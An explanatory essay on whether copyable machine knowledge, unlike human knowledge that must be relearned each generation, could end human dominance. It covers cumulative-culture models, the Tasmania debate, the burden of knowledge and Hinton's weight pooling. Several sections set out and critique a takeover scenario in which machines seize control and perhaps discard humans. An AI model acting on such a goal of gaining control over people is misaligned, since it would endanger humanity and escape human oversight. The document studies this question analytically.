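# Machine knowledge that does not die with its holder, and what it means for human dominance and survival

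## What is non-generational knowledge, and why is it linked to human dominance?

Non-generational knowledge is knowledge that can be copied exactly, so nobody has to relearn it when its holder dies or breaks down. Most human expertise can't be copied this way, so each generation spends years relearning what the last one knew. A trained AI system is stored as a computer file, which can outlast the machine that runs it. Some scientists and writers infer from this difference that machines will come to know more than people, and that humans will then no longer be the dominant species on Earth and may even die out.

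A surgeon's education often lasts more than two decades, as the biologist Hyunjin Shim notes in *Immortal AI, Mortal Life* (2026). When a surgeon who has spent thirty years on one difficult operation dies, her articles and the people she trained remain. But her sense of how hard to pull on a piece of tissue survives only as far as her trainees have developed their own version of it through years of practice. A neural network that has learned to read medical scans is stored in a file. An engineer can copy that file to a second computer, which will then read scans as well as the first. If the first computer burns, nothing the network learned is lost, as long as the file exists somewhere else.

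### Knowledge, weights and copies

Knowledge here means stored information that improves performance at some task. Philosophers usually require more, such as truth and good reasons for belief, but this looser definition covers both the surgeon's manual skill and the network's file. It leaves open whether a network understands anything. Generational turnover is the replacement of knowledge holders by new ones who must learn it again. The surgeon's death and her trainees' long apprenticeship are an example.

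A neural network's knowledge is stored in its weights, the numbers that record the strengths of the connections between its simulated neurons. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, explained in a WBUR interview, *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says we can’t afford to get it wrong* (2025), that a brain learns by changing the strengths of the connections between its neurons. A computer can simulate this with a large number of "pretend neurons" and pretend connections. The strengths start out random, and the difficulty in training is working out which to increase and which to decrease. Because the weights are only numbers, another suitable computer can hold the same ones and do the same work. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) quotes Hinton's 2022 conclusion that "the knowledge does not die when the hardware dies."

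A copy is one running instance of a model. Many copies can share the same weights, and switching one off does not erase them. A model generation is a released version of a model, which its developer later replaces with a successor. The word "generation" can mislead, because the old weights can survive this replacement. Depending on how the developer trains it, the successor may build on those weights or learn again from the beginning.

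A printer can reproduce a surgical textbook without an error, and libraries have kept texts for far longer than any surgeon has lived. The text of a book is therefore non-generational in the strict sense. Most of the skill it describes is not, because reading the textbook does not make someone able to operate, and each generation has to turn the text back into skill. A computer that loads a model's weights can perform the task without this conversion.

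Machine knowledge can have three separate properties, which people often confuse when they call it immortal. Knowledge persists if none of it is lost, accumulates if more is added, and is transmissible to the extent that others can get it quickly and completely. A library's knowledge persists, but it grows only because people go on writing. A surgeon accumulates knowledge throughout her working life and can slowly transmit some of it, but whatever she has not passed on is lost when she dies. A stored file of model weights persists and can be transmitted almost perfectly, but copying it adds no knowledge, since the thousandth copy starts with exactly what the first one had. Any claim that machines will overtake people therefore needs separate evidence of persistence and accumulation.

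### What dominance means

Dominance here means having more influence than any other kind of agent over what happens on Earth, including the fate of other species. Biologists often use the word to mean abundance instead. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018), in *The biomass distribution on Earth*, estimated the mass of carbon in every major group of living things and called plants the dominant kingdom, since they hold about 450 of the 550 billion tonnes in all living things. Humans account for about 0.06 billion tonnes, roughly a hundredth of one percent of the total.

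Among mammals, however, humans and their livestock make up some 96 percent of the mass. Bar-On and colleagues put livestock at about 0.1 billion tonnes of carbon and all wild mammals together at about 0.007 billion. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025), a study led by Lior Greenspoon, measures whole body mass rather than carbon, so its totals are larger. In the 1850s, wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes, roughly as much as humans and their domesticated mammals combined. Humans and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes. The Weizmann Institute, where Greenspoon works, says wild mammals have fallen to about 60 million tonnes, which puts the share of humans and their domesticated mammals at about 95 percent.

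These numbers alone are weak evidence of dominance, although the institute presented them as showing the extent of "humanity's dominance" and popular writers on AI use them for the same purpose. On the 2018 figures, Antarctic krill, a single species of small crustacean, weighs nearly as much as humanity, and so do the world's termites, yet neither controls what happens to whales or forests. Livestock outweigh people, but people decide how many livestock live. What humans have done to other species is better evidence. Bar-On and colleagues report that human activity contributed to the extinction of around half of all large land mammal species between about 50,000 and 3,000 years ago, and that whaling and other hunting at sea cut the mass of marine mammals about fivefold. A successor would have to take over that sort of influence.

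Intelligence is one possible explanation of human dominance, but writers easily treat the two as the same thing. In a popular version of the argument, Dave Rollo, a policy specialist at CASSE, a group critical of economic growth, writes in *Growth Mania and the AI Extinction Threat* that humans have dominated the planet largely because of their intelligence, so a more intelligent silicon "species" could replace them. The historian Yuval Noah Harari attributes human power to cooperation instead. He told Czech television that an individual person is not much stronger or cleverer than other animals, and that humans came to dominate the planet by building banks, courts, religions and states, through which millions of strangers cooperate. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 reported his remarks in *„Oamenii sunt vacile viitorului”, spune Yuval Harari. Ce înseamnă avertismentul celebrului istoric*.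 If Harari is right, a machine could be far more intelligent than any person and still have little influence because it lacked institutions to carry out its decisions. It could also gain influence by working inside existing human institutions, which is the danger that concerns him.

Survival means the continued existence of human populations, with or without dominance. Nearly every other living species, including horses and cattle, survives without being dominant. A forecast that humans will lose their dominance therefore does not by itself predict extinction, though the two often appear together.

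### From Butler to the 2020s

The question entered print on 13 June 1863, four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter in The Press of Christchurch, New Zealand. Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep there, proposed that machines were a new kingdom of life, descended from the lever as animals descend from simpler animals. He wrote that usefulness to people played the part among machines that natural selection plays in nature. Butler asked what creature would be man's "successor in the supremacy of the earth" and answered that people were building it by giving machines more and more power to regulate and move themselves.

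Much of the letter is comic, and Butler pictured "a fertile union between two steam engines", but he also worked out what would follow. Humans would become to the machines what the horse and the dog are to humans, and would probably live more comfortably than before. The machines would have reason to treat people well because they would need them for food, repairs and the building of new machines. Butler nevertheless called for the destruction of every machine, and added that if readers replied that this was impossible, their servitude had already begun. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), an imaginary society has destroyed most of its mechanical inventions out of the same fear.

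Butler's machines are long-lived because their parts can be replaced. He asked what machine "dies entirely in every part at one and the same instant", but learning has almost no role in his letter. The mathematician Alan Turing came closer to discussing learning in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme. If people built thinking machines, he said, there would be "no question of the machines dying", and they could converse with one another to sharpen their wits. He concluded that we should therefore expect them to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*. Turing had already linked knowledge that does not die to control over the Earth, though only in a few sentences and with little supporting detail.

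For decades the idea stayed largely speculative because no machine learned enough to make it pressing. It drew wider attention in the 2010s, when the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that AI would supersede humans, a warning that *Mocking AI Panic* sets beside Butler's and Turing's. In the 2020s, large neural networks meant the argument applied to real systems, and Hinton gave it its best-known modern form when he said, "we've got immortality, but it's not for us," as MIT Sloan reported. Butler's letter spread on social media around the start of 2025 after Peter Wildeford, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, drew attention to it, according to Slashdot's *161 Years Ago, a New Zealand Sheep Farmer Predicted AI Doom*. Scholars still disagree widely, and *Becoming human in the age of AI* describes views ranging from high optimism to forecasts that the three-million-year-old *Homo*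 lineage will end.

### The argument in five premises

Most writers give only two or three steps of the argument and leave the rest to the reader. The full argument is as follows.

1. Human dominance rests on accumulated knowledge.
2. Generational turnover slows that accumulation, because each new person must learn again what earlier people knew.
3. Machines escape the slowdown, because their knowledge is non-generational.
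4. Greater knowledge brings control.
5. Losing control endangers human survival.

The first premise is narrower than Rollo's claim about intelligence. A person born 50,000 years ago may have been as clever as one born today, but could not have run a whaling fleet. The first premise is also compatible with Harari's emphasis on cooperation, provided that courts and banks count as things people had to learn to build and must keep learning to run. The plainest recent statement of the second premise is Shim's remark that individual human understanding is in a sense "resetting" with each generation.

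The third premise is about machines. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, concluded that large-scale digital computation is "probably far better at acquiring knowledge" than biological computation. The argument needs this claim about accumulation, which is stronger than the observation that files persist. It also needs enough time for machines to overtake people, who have a head start. If machines do overtake people, the fourth premise links what machines know to what they can bring about, and so to the end of human dominance.

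Only the conclusion about survival needs the fifth premise, and someone can accept the other four without it. Butler came close to this when he predicted a comfortable domestication for humans. He reasoned that machines would depend on people, but allowed that this would last only until machines could reproduce without help. Hinton describes the same dependence when he says that AI might keep people around for a while to run the power stations, and "after that, maybe not". He suggests one way for people to survive alongside more intelligent machines, which is to make the machines care about them. IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) reported him saying in October 2026 that humanity would be "toast" without that.

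Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes how the danger could arise without hostility. In an interview summarised in InternetUA's *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом, який витіснить людей* (2026, in Ukrainian), he imagined robots that decide to cover California with data centres and find people's houses in the way. He observed that people keep horses because they find them useful or like them, and destroy ants that get in their way. On this account, human survival after a loss of control would depend on the machines' goals and on whether human needs interfered with those goals.

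Tegmark also calls superintelligent AI a new species, because he takes a species to be essentially something that can preserve its complexity and copy itself. Such comparisons, drawn from evolutionary biology and ecology, are separate support for the conclusion. *Rise of artificial general intelligence* offers a general one: species that fail to adapt to a changing environment die out, so humans who fail to adapt to their own technology may make room for superintelligent artificial beings. None of the five premises requires that a machine be a species or that natural selection act on it. The argument from knowledge could therefore hold even if a biological comparison failed, and a sound comparison could give reason to expect displacement even if generational turnover put humans at very little disadvantage.

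## How does human knowledge survive the people who hold it?

Most human knowledge outlives its holders because younger people learn it before the holders die. They seldom learn it perfectly, so a society loses a little with each generation, and its knowledge grows only if people make improvements faster than they lose old skills. The argument's second premise, that generational turnover slows accumulation, is about this balance between improvement and loss.

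### The ratchet

The psychologist Michael Tomasello compared human culture to a ratchet, a toothed wheel that turns only forward. One person improves a tool, others learn the improved version, and the next improvement starts from there. Knowledge that grows this way is called cumulative culture. Other animals also learn from one another, and chimpanzees have local traditions and some teaching. But *The origins of human cumulative culture* reports no evidence so far that chimpanzees have accumulated improvements beyond tools with three parts.

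Tomasello also argued that the roughly six million years since the human line split from the other great apes was too short a time for natural selection to have produced toolmaking, language and complex societies one by one. A single adaptation for learning from others would have been enough, because people could then have developed the rest through culture.

The anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson developed this into a general explanation of human success, arguing that cumulative culture matters more than individual intelligence. Their evidence includes tools that no single user could have designed. The foragers of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps, using seven tools, four kinds of wood and six other materials. Someone could learn to make one without knowing why each step worked.

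In an experiment described in ASU News' *Can technology improve even though people don't understand what they are doing?* (2019), participants improved a simple physical device by moving weights on it, but their understanding of it did not improve systematically. In a second version, participants could also write down why they had placed the weights where they did. Most of these theories were wrong or incomplete, and Maxime Derex, one of the researchers, said they kept participants from finding better solutions.

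The main objection is that somebody still has to think of the improvements, so individual reasoning may deserve more of the credit. Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, tested this with a computer task in which people and learning bots built virtual artefacts. They found that human reasoning played an important part in producing innovations. But groups made more complex artefacts than any isolated person could in the same time, and they did best when they were large, partly connected and able to learn from each other easily.

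Another rival explanation, which Harari prefers, is cooperation. It is hard to separate from culture, since people who cooperate also have more people to learn from. Researchers have proposed that cumulative culture requires teaching, specialisation and shared intentionality (the ability to treat a task as something "we" are doing). If they are right, cooperation may have come first and made cumulative culture possible.

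This dispute affects the argument about machines because, if each generation could reason its way back to most of what it needed, relearning would take humans little effort. The Fuegian arrow suggests otherwise, at least for technology, because so many of the arrow's details are hard to work out alone.

### Henrich's model

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, expressed the balance between loss and improvement as an equation. It models a population of N learners who differ in some skill, such as making fishing nets. In each generation, every learner tries to copy the most skilled person. Most end up less skilled than she is. The gap between her skill and the most common result among her copiers is α. A few end up better, through a lucky mistake or a successful experiment. The spread of all the copiers' results is β.

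Henrich assumes that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side. Two things then change the average skill:

1. Learners gain by choosing whom to copy. The best person in a group of N is better than the average by β × ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. Larger groups tend to have better best members.
2. Learners lose by copying badly. Their results differ from the expert's by −α + 0.577β on average. The 0.577 is a mathematical constant, and it appears because the long tail pulls the average above the most common result.

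The sum is the change in average skill per generation:

**change = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)**

The two parts of human error therefore work in opposite directions. If everyone makes the same mistakes, α is large, β is small and the skill decays. If their mistakes vary widely, some will be improvements that the next generation can copy.

If α is seven times β for a difficult skill, the population breaks even when ln N equals 7 − 0.577, or at about 616 learners. A population of 400 loses skill in every generation, while one of 10,000 gains it. Because the change in skill depends on the logarithm of N, having 25 times as many learners adds only about 3.2β per generation. The table uses β as the unit of skill, except in the last row, where both quantities are zero.

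| Quality of copying | Change with 400 learners | Change with 10,000 learners |
|---|---|---|
| α = 7, β = 1 | −0.43 | +2.79 |
| α = 0.577, β = 1 | +5.99 | +9.21 |
| α = 0, β = 1 | +6.57 | +9.79 |
| α = 0, β = 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second row is the case with no loss on average. This differs from α = 0 because α describes the most common copy. When α is zero, the most common copy matches the expert and the average copy is slightly better than she is. In both cases, any population of two or more improves.

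The last row shows exact copying. Henrich's equation assumes that people differ in skill only because they copy imperfectly, so with exact copying everyone would already be equally skilled. If a population started with varied skills, one round of exact copying would bring everyone up to the level of the best person, and then improvement would stop. Exact copying neither loses nor adds anything, as when an engineer copies a file of model weights.

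Nobody has used these equations to measure a real tradition from start to finish. Henrich hoped archaeologists would estimate α and β by experiment, so the figure of 616 illustrates the mechanism and does not describe a real society.

The model also relies on learners recognising who is best. Cox and Adams (2026), in *A Neural Network model of Cultural Evolution*, show how much this matters using very simple agents, each a single simulated neuron. The agents could settle on either of two solutions, and Cox and Adams treated the one that was harder to find as more useful. A single agent with the harder solution, among 99 with the easier one, gave it up when all teachers had equal influence, but the other 99 adopted its solution when better teachers had enough extra influence. However, Cox and Adams calculated that extra influence from the right answer itself, whereas people have to use results,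 reputation or guesswork to decide whom to copy.

### Tasmania and its critics

Henrich built his model to explain what happened in Tasmania. People reached it on foot from Australia about 34,000 years ago. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago the sea covered the land bridge, isolating the Tasmanians for some ten thousand years. By his count they had about 24 kinds of tool when Europeans arrived, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, fishing nets and sewn bark canoes.

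Some of the difference seems to have come from loss. At the Rocky Cape site, stone tools outnumbered bone tools by three to one 7,000 years ago and by fifteen to one 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappear about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones disappear from sites all over the island at around the same time, although fish had been a large part of the diet. Meanwhile, the stone tools gradually got better.

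The model predicts this mixed pattern when N falls. Henrich starts from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at European contact, leaves out children and older people, allows for men and women learning different crafts, and arrives at about 800 learners for any one craft. In his equation, a group of that size can maintain a skill only if α is less than about 7.3 times β, so simple skills can keep improving while harder ones decay. A gifted person may reinvent a lost tool, but successive copiers make it less and less well until it disappears again.

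Henrich disputes other archaeologists' suggestion that the Tasmanians gave up fishing and warm clothing because these weren't worth the effort in their climate. He compares Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, which is colder and offered similar food. The people there fished, sewed capes and hunted with bows, nets and barbed spears. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and kept up contact with the mainland to their north. Henrich also cites the Torres Islands in the Pacific, whose inhabitants had apparently lost the ability to build seaworthy canoes, though their ancestors must have arrived in them.

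Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject much of this. They say bone points are the only type of artefact the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Later Tasmanians, they add, made harder things, such as woven baskets, waterproof shelters and seaworthy bark canoes. Henrich describes Tasmanian boats as crude canoe-rafts that women pulled along while swimming, so the two sides disagree even about what people had when Europeans arrived. Much of Henrich's list consists of things the Tasmanians had either lost "or never developed", and it is also uncertain whether the fish bones show that they once fished. One archaeologist has argued that the bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals, though this would not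 explain why seal bones continue in the record after fish bones stop.

The second objection is to the assumption that everyone copies the most skilled person. Field studies suggest that children in small societies learn mostly from their parents. Vaesen and colleagues report simulations in which population size has no link to skill when people learn only from their parents or copy whatever is most common. When people copy at random, a link appears only for some population sizes.

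Henrich had considered learning from parents. If people copy the best person part of the time and their parents otherwise, his equation gives slower change but the same break-even population. This holds only if children lose nothing on average when they learn from their parents. If they do lose something, a society needs more people to break even. If nobody ever copies the best person, the mechanism doesn't operate at all.

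Tests on real societies have mostly gone against the population effect. Vaesen and colleagues found eight tests that compared it with at least one other possible cause, and only two supported it. In four, toolkits varied only with environmental risk. Evidence from farmers and herders supports the idea more than evidence from foragers does. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) studied 40 farming and herding groups and found that the larger ones had richer and more complex toolkits. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact* (2023) still describes the hypothesis as highly debated. The evidence is weakest for foragers such as the Tasmanians, the kind of society the model was meant to explain.

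### Testing group size in the laboratory

In 2013 Derex, then at the University of Montpellier, and his colleagues tried to test the effect directly. According to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*, 366 male students played a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 over 15 rounds. They watched a video showing how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net, then tried to make them. After each round, a player could see how much food the others in the group had got and spend 40 seconds studying how one of them had built a tool.

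At first, most players made slightly worse arrowheads than the one in the video and much worse nets. By the end, according to Science News' *Bigger numbers, not better brains, smarten human cultures*, only the groups of 8 and 16 were making better arrowheads than the one in the video, and only they were making nets as good as the original.

The anthropologist Dwight Read had already criticised the theory, and Henrich (2006) had replied to him in *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models*. Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the Montpellier data and concluded that larger groups had performed worse. They argued that if members of large groups had been as capable as players in small groups, more of the large groups should have kept making nets.

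In *Derex et al. reply*, Derex (2014) answered that individuals in larger groups were, if anything, more likely to make nets, though the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). The reply also estimated that a player alone would have had an 80 percent chance of making only arrowheads by the last round. If players acted independently, a pair would lose the net about 64 percent of the time and a group of sixteen only about 3 percent. A larger group can therefore preserve a difficult skill without making anybody better at it. Derex counts this as support for the group-size hypothesis, because size is supposed to help mainly by raising the chance that someone keeps the skill.

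Other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people benefit from having more predecessors to learn from. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes one, led by Michael Muthukrishna, in which successive groups of learners performed tasks such as tying complex knots. Those who could learn from five predecessors made much more progress than those who had only one. In the paper-plane experiment reported in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, however, flight distances improved over the generations when people saw one earlier plane but not when they saw two or four. The researchers suspected that the extra examples had overloaded people's working memory. Participants who saw one plane also improved about as much as people working alone, which gives the defenders of individual reasoning some support.

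These studies show that having more teachers can help when learners can tell whose work is best and have time to study it. But laboratory experiments lasting a few hours can't establish what happened in Tasmania over thousands of years. The more basic point in Henrich's model, that a skill declines through imperfect copying unless something makes up for the loss, doesn't depend on who is right about Tasmania.

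### The burden of knowledge

A society that avoids these losses has a different problem, because each new generation has more to learn. The economist Benjamin Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, starts from the observation that knowledge in someone's head can't change owners in an instant the way a machine can. People are born knowing very little and take in information slowly. As knowledge accumulates, an inventor must either study for longer or learn a smaller part of the field.

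Jones looked for both responses in American patents from 1963 to 1999 and used public records to find the ages of about 55,000 inventors. He measured three trends:

- Inventors were getting older when they first obtained a patent. The average age rose by about 0.66 years per decade among those who first appeared in the data after 1985, between the ages of 25 and 35.
- They were becoming more specialised, by about 6 percent per decade. The measure was how often someone working alone moved to a different technical field between one patent and the next.
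- Teams were growing. The average patent listed 1.73 inventors in 1975 and 2.33 at the end of the period, a rise of 35 percent.

Longer education alone might only mean that inventors were learning about more subjects. Longer study combined with narrower expertise is harder to explain, unless the frontier of knowledge had moved further away. The ages need some caution because the inventors whose birthdays Jones could find were not a random sample. He also accepts that each trend, taken separately, could have another cause.

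Jones found that inventors obtained their first patent at about 29 in 31 of 36 technical fields, whether they worked on furniture or X-rays. Team sizes varied much more, from an average of 1.41 people for amusement devices to 2.91 for drugs. Jones suggests that few people would choose a field that took much longer to learn but paid no better, so fields with more to learn attract narrower specialists, who then have to work together. Dividing up the knowledge leaves each person with less to relearn but makes them more dependent on one another.

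What remains still takes time out of a working life. *Age and Great Invention* (Jones, 2010) found that innovators were productive over a narrowing part of their lives. Other things being equal, fewer productive years mean less output per person, and the loss is greater if people are most able when young. Jones's finding is the best direct evidence for the second premise, although it concerns innovators and not human knowledge in general.

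### What writing saves

A written description can outlast everyone who understood it when it was new. Patents, for example, cite earlier patents, which cite still earlier ones, and Jones used the number of patents in this tree to estimate how much knowledge lay behind an invention. An inventor can use that knowledge without having met anyone who produced it.

In terms of Henrich's model, a library adds the dead to the group a learner can choose an expert from, and a good diagram reduces how much is lost in copying. Neither makes reading faster. Writing even adds to the burden of knowledge, because a new inventor has to find what matters among everything earlier inventors recorded.

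Institutions keep some of the knowledge that writing leaves out. A university or an engineering firm can replace all its members over fifty years and still teach the same skills, as long as newcomers overlap with the people they replace. It can also hold far more knowledge than any one member. Vaesen and colleagues note that specialists can spend their practice time on a few difficult tasks, so their society can maintain harder skills even though fewer people learn each one. None of this requires writing, and the Tasmanians passed on much of their knowledge through songs, dances and stories.

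Tacit skill, which people can demonstrate but can't fully put into words, is much less secure. The invention of the microprocessor shows how few people may hold it. Ted Hoff had the original idea and developed the design with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn it into a working chip. According to a history that Jones quotes, "probably only one person in the world" did, the engineer Federico Faggin. Hoff and Mazor's design could have survived on paper, but without Faggin somebody would have had to work out again how to make the chip.

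Faggin could teach what he knew, as most experts can, but teaching takes years, and teacher and student both have to be alive. Recovering a lost skill is slow. The people of the Banks Islands, near the Torres Islands, had stopped making canoes for a time. By the middle of the nineteenth century, people on the largest island were relearning the skill, but Henrich reports that their canoes were still cruder than the old ones and not good enough for travel beyond the local islands.

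### Are the limits mostly biological?

Some people who write about AI think the limits on humans' ability to accumulate knowledge are mostly biological. Humans take in information slowly, learn less easily as they age, need sleep, die, and can't copy what is in their heads. A machine without these limits should then be able to accumulate knowledge much faster.

The claim is right about several of the limits above. Death is biological, and so is the slow rate at which a student absorbs a subject. Better schools can raise that rate, but Jones thinks it "probably faces physiological limits". The overloaded memory of the people folding paper planes is also a biological limit.

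Biology is much worse at explaining why some societies have accumulated more than others. Henrich assumes that people everywhere have the same mental abilities, and he explains the Tasmanian losses by rising seas and lost contacts. Vaesen and colleagues mention population pressure, specialisation and environmental risk as other possible causes, none of which is a difference in people's brains. They find problems with all three and call for more research. Henrich even suggests that Neanderthals may have had simpler tools than modern humans because they lived in smaller and less sociable groups. Still, a biological limit that everyone shares can hold back every society without explaining why they differ.

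A better test is to imagine removing the biological limits. An inventor who never aged would need to learn her field only once, saving the years of study that each new inventor now spends. She might also cling to old ideas and block newcomers, which raises the separate question of whether science speeds up when scientists die. If others could copy her skill exactly, even Faggin's kind of knowledge would be safe. But her experiments would still take as long and often fail. If the easier discoveries in her field had already been made, the next one would be harder to find however long she lived.

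Economists call this last possibility "fishing out". During the twentieth century, the number of researchers grew rapidly while productivity growth stayed flat. Fishing out and the burden of knowledge could each explain this, and they have the same kind of effect in Jones's growth equation. We therefore can't tell from the aggregate figures how much faster knowledge would have grown if nobody had needed to relearn it.

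## How can machine knowledge be copied and pooled?

The same weights work on any suitable computer, so engineers can run many copies of a network at once, train each copy on different data, and combine what they learn by averaging the changes in their weights. Hinton thinks this pooling is one of the main reasons large chatbots know far more than any one person. Pooling matters to the argument about dominance because it can bring together what thousands of copies have learned, which copying a file alone can't do.

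### Mortal and immortal computation

Hinton coined the term "mortal computation" in a 2022 paper that proposed the Forward-Forward algorithm, a new way to train neural networks. He used it for computation whose learned values "are only useful for that specific hardware instance" (quoted in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*), so the knowledge disappears with the hardware.

Knowledge is hard to copy between analog chips because they represent numbers by physical quantities such as voltages, and no two chips leave the factory exactly alike. Suppose one connection passes 10 percent more current than it should on chip A, and 10 percent less on chip B. If the task needs a strength of 1.0, training will set this connection on chip A to about 0.91, because 0.91 × 1.1 is about 1.0. On chip B the same setting gives 0.91 × 0.9, or about 0.82. The setting makes up for a flaw that chip B doesn't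 have, and over billions of connections such errors would probably ruin the result.

Brains differ from one another much more than these chips do, because even their wiring varies. Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), an unsigned summary of a lecture at Queen's University, reports Hinton's view that the connection strengths in one person's brain are useless in anyone else's. A surgeon's trainee would gain nothing from a perfect list of the connection strengths in the surgeon's brain.

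Digital hardware ignores small physical differences. A circuit treats every voltage in one range as 0 and every voltage in another range as 1, so two slightly different chips can run the same program. A stored network can therefore outlast the machines that ran it. Hinton said at Queen's that churches claim they can resurrect the dead, but computer scientists really can do it, at least for digital things.

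The weights still need a machine that can run them. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* defines an immortal computation as a combination of basic reference computations, and any system that runs it must be able to perform those basic computations. If people lost the ability to build such hardware, the weights might survive but be useless.

### The energy cost of exact copies

Computing exactly with digital hardware uses a lot of energy, because transistors have to run at high power to switch reliably between 0 and 1. An analog circuit can multiply two numbers in one physical step if one is represented as a voltage and the other as a conductance, because the charge that flows each second is their product. A digital computer that multiplies two 16-bit numbers by the pencil-and-paper method must combine each bit of one with each bit of the other, which takes 256 single-bit operations. This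 is probably where Hinton gets his estimate, in the Queen's lecture, that the analog method needs about 256 times fewer bit operations. The ratio doesn't measure how much energy a brain or an analog computer would save.

Some researchers think the saving is worth the loss of copying. *Mortal Computation* (2023) argues that artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) may need mortal computation, and discusses its advantages in light of problems such as climate change. Such machines would also have generational turnover, so the argument's third premise, that machines escape it, is true only of digital machines.

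For now, digital machines also have the better learning method. Backpropagation uses calculus to work backwards from the error in a network's output and find how a small change in each weight would affect that error. This requires an accurate description of what the hardware does, which engineers have for digital chips but not for analog chips, each of which has its own quirks. Hinton says backpropagation scales much better than any procedure yet found for analog hardware. For his May 2023 Cambridge lecture, *Two Paths to Intelligence*, he promised to describe a possible substitute, an algorithm that could learn on analog hardware without a good model of that hardware, according to *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), a page from the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER).

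### Averaging the changes

Hinton described pooling in a 2026 podcast interview, which CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage* quotes. The procedure has five steps:

1. Engineers load the same weights onto many computers.
2. Each copy processes different data.
3. Each copy computes how every one of its weights should change to fit that data better.
4. For each weight, the system averages the changes from all the copies.
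5. Every copy applies the average change. The copies are now identical again, and the next round can start.

Suppose two copies of a model, A and B, both start with a particular weight at 1.0. Training on its own data would change that weight by −0.2 in A and +0.1 in B. Averaging the changes gives −0.05, which moves both copies to 0.95. Averaging the weights gives the same result, because A would have moved to 0.8 and B to 1.1. Hinton can therefore describe averaging weight changes in his 2023 abstract and averaging the weights themselves in the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*. The two methods are equivalent only because both copies started at the same value.

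OhmyNews' *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가*, a Korean opinion piece critical of Hinton, asks how anyone could settle the matter when one server's data call for a lower weight and another's for a higher one. Averaging produces a compromise, as ordinary training does all the time, but the compromise may be wrong for both copies. Suppose the weight sets the dose of a drug, and copy A has learned from children's records while copy B has learned from adults'. A network with only this weight would recommend an in-between dose for everyone. A larger network that also receives the patient's age could use other weights to tell the two groups apart and, over many rounds of training, learn both doses.

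Averaging also weakens rare lessons. If one copy in a thousand computes a change of −0.2 and the others compute no change, the average is −0.0002. Every copy receives the lesson, but at a thousandth of its original strength, so the network will usually need to be trained on it again, in other copies or later rounds, before its behaviour changes much. This qualifies Hinton's May 2023 statement, quoted in Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, that "whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it".

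People in Henrich's model try to copy whoever is most skilled. Plain averaging, by contrast, gives every copy the same influence, so a discovery made by only one copy can be lost, as in Cox and Adams' simulation. Engineers could instead load the best-performing copy's weights onto every machine. They would then keep its discovery in full but lose whatever the other copies had learned.

If the copies process equal shares of the data, averaging their weight changes gives the same result as one copy processing all the data before adjusting its weights. Pooling therefore lets ten thousand copies do in a day what would take one copy about 27 years, leaving aside the time they spend communicating.

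Hinton explained the advantage to his audience at Queen's by imagining a thousand new students at a university with a thousand courses. Each student takes one course, they keep sharing their connection strengths, and after a few years they all know the content of every course. Pooling lets them divide the studying without dividing the knowledge, whereas Jones's inventors had to specialise, so each knew only part of it.

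Hinton made the same case in Oxford's Romanes Lecture on 19 February 2024 (University of Oxford, *Romanes Lecture*, 2024). In his Bristol abstract, he writes that large chatbots know "thousands of times more than any one person". That is plausible for the range of subjects they can answer questions about, but knowledge has no agreed unit, and such a count would miss much of a surgeon's skill.

### How much do copies exchange?

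Hinton often compares pooling with speech. He estimates that a sentence carries roughly 100 bits, where a bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely possibilities. His figure for pooling has varied from talk to talk. The table compares two of his figures with the size of a complete exchange in a model with a trillion weights, each stored as a 16-bit number.

| Exchange between copies | Bits | Number of 100-bit sentences |
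|---|---|---|
| Hinton's figure in a lecture summarised by Stellar Moments | 1 billion | 10 million |
| Hinton's 2026 figure for a trillion connections, from CEOInterviews | about 1 trillion | about 10 billion |
| A trillion 16-bit weights | 16 trillion (1.6 × 10¹³) | 160 billion |

The difference in speed is just as large. At Hinton's rate of about six bits a word, someone speaking 150 words a minute transmits 15 bits a second. That speaker would need about 34,000 years, without a pause, to transmit 16 trillion bits. A network link that carries 100 billion bits a second could do it in under three minutes.

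But the number of bits sent is a poor measure of the knowledge sent. A trillion random weights take up as much space as a trillion trained ones. Two copies that process the same data still exchange an update for every weight, although neither gains any knowledge from the other. A short sentence can matter a great deal because of what the listener already knows. "The bridge has collapsed" is enough to make a driver choose another route, because she already knows where the bridge is and that a car can't cross a collapsed one.

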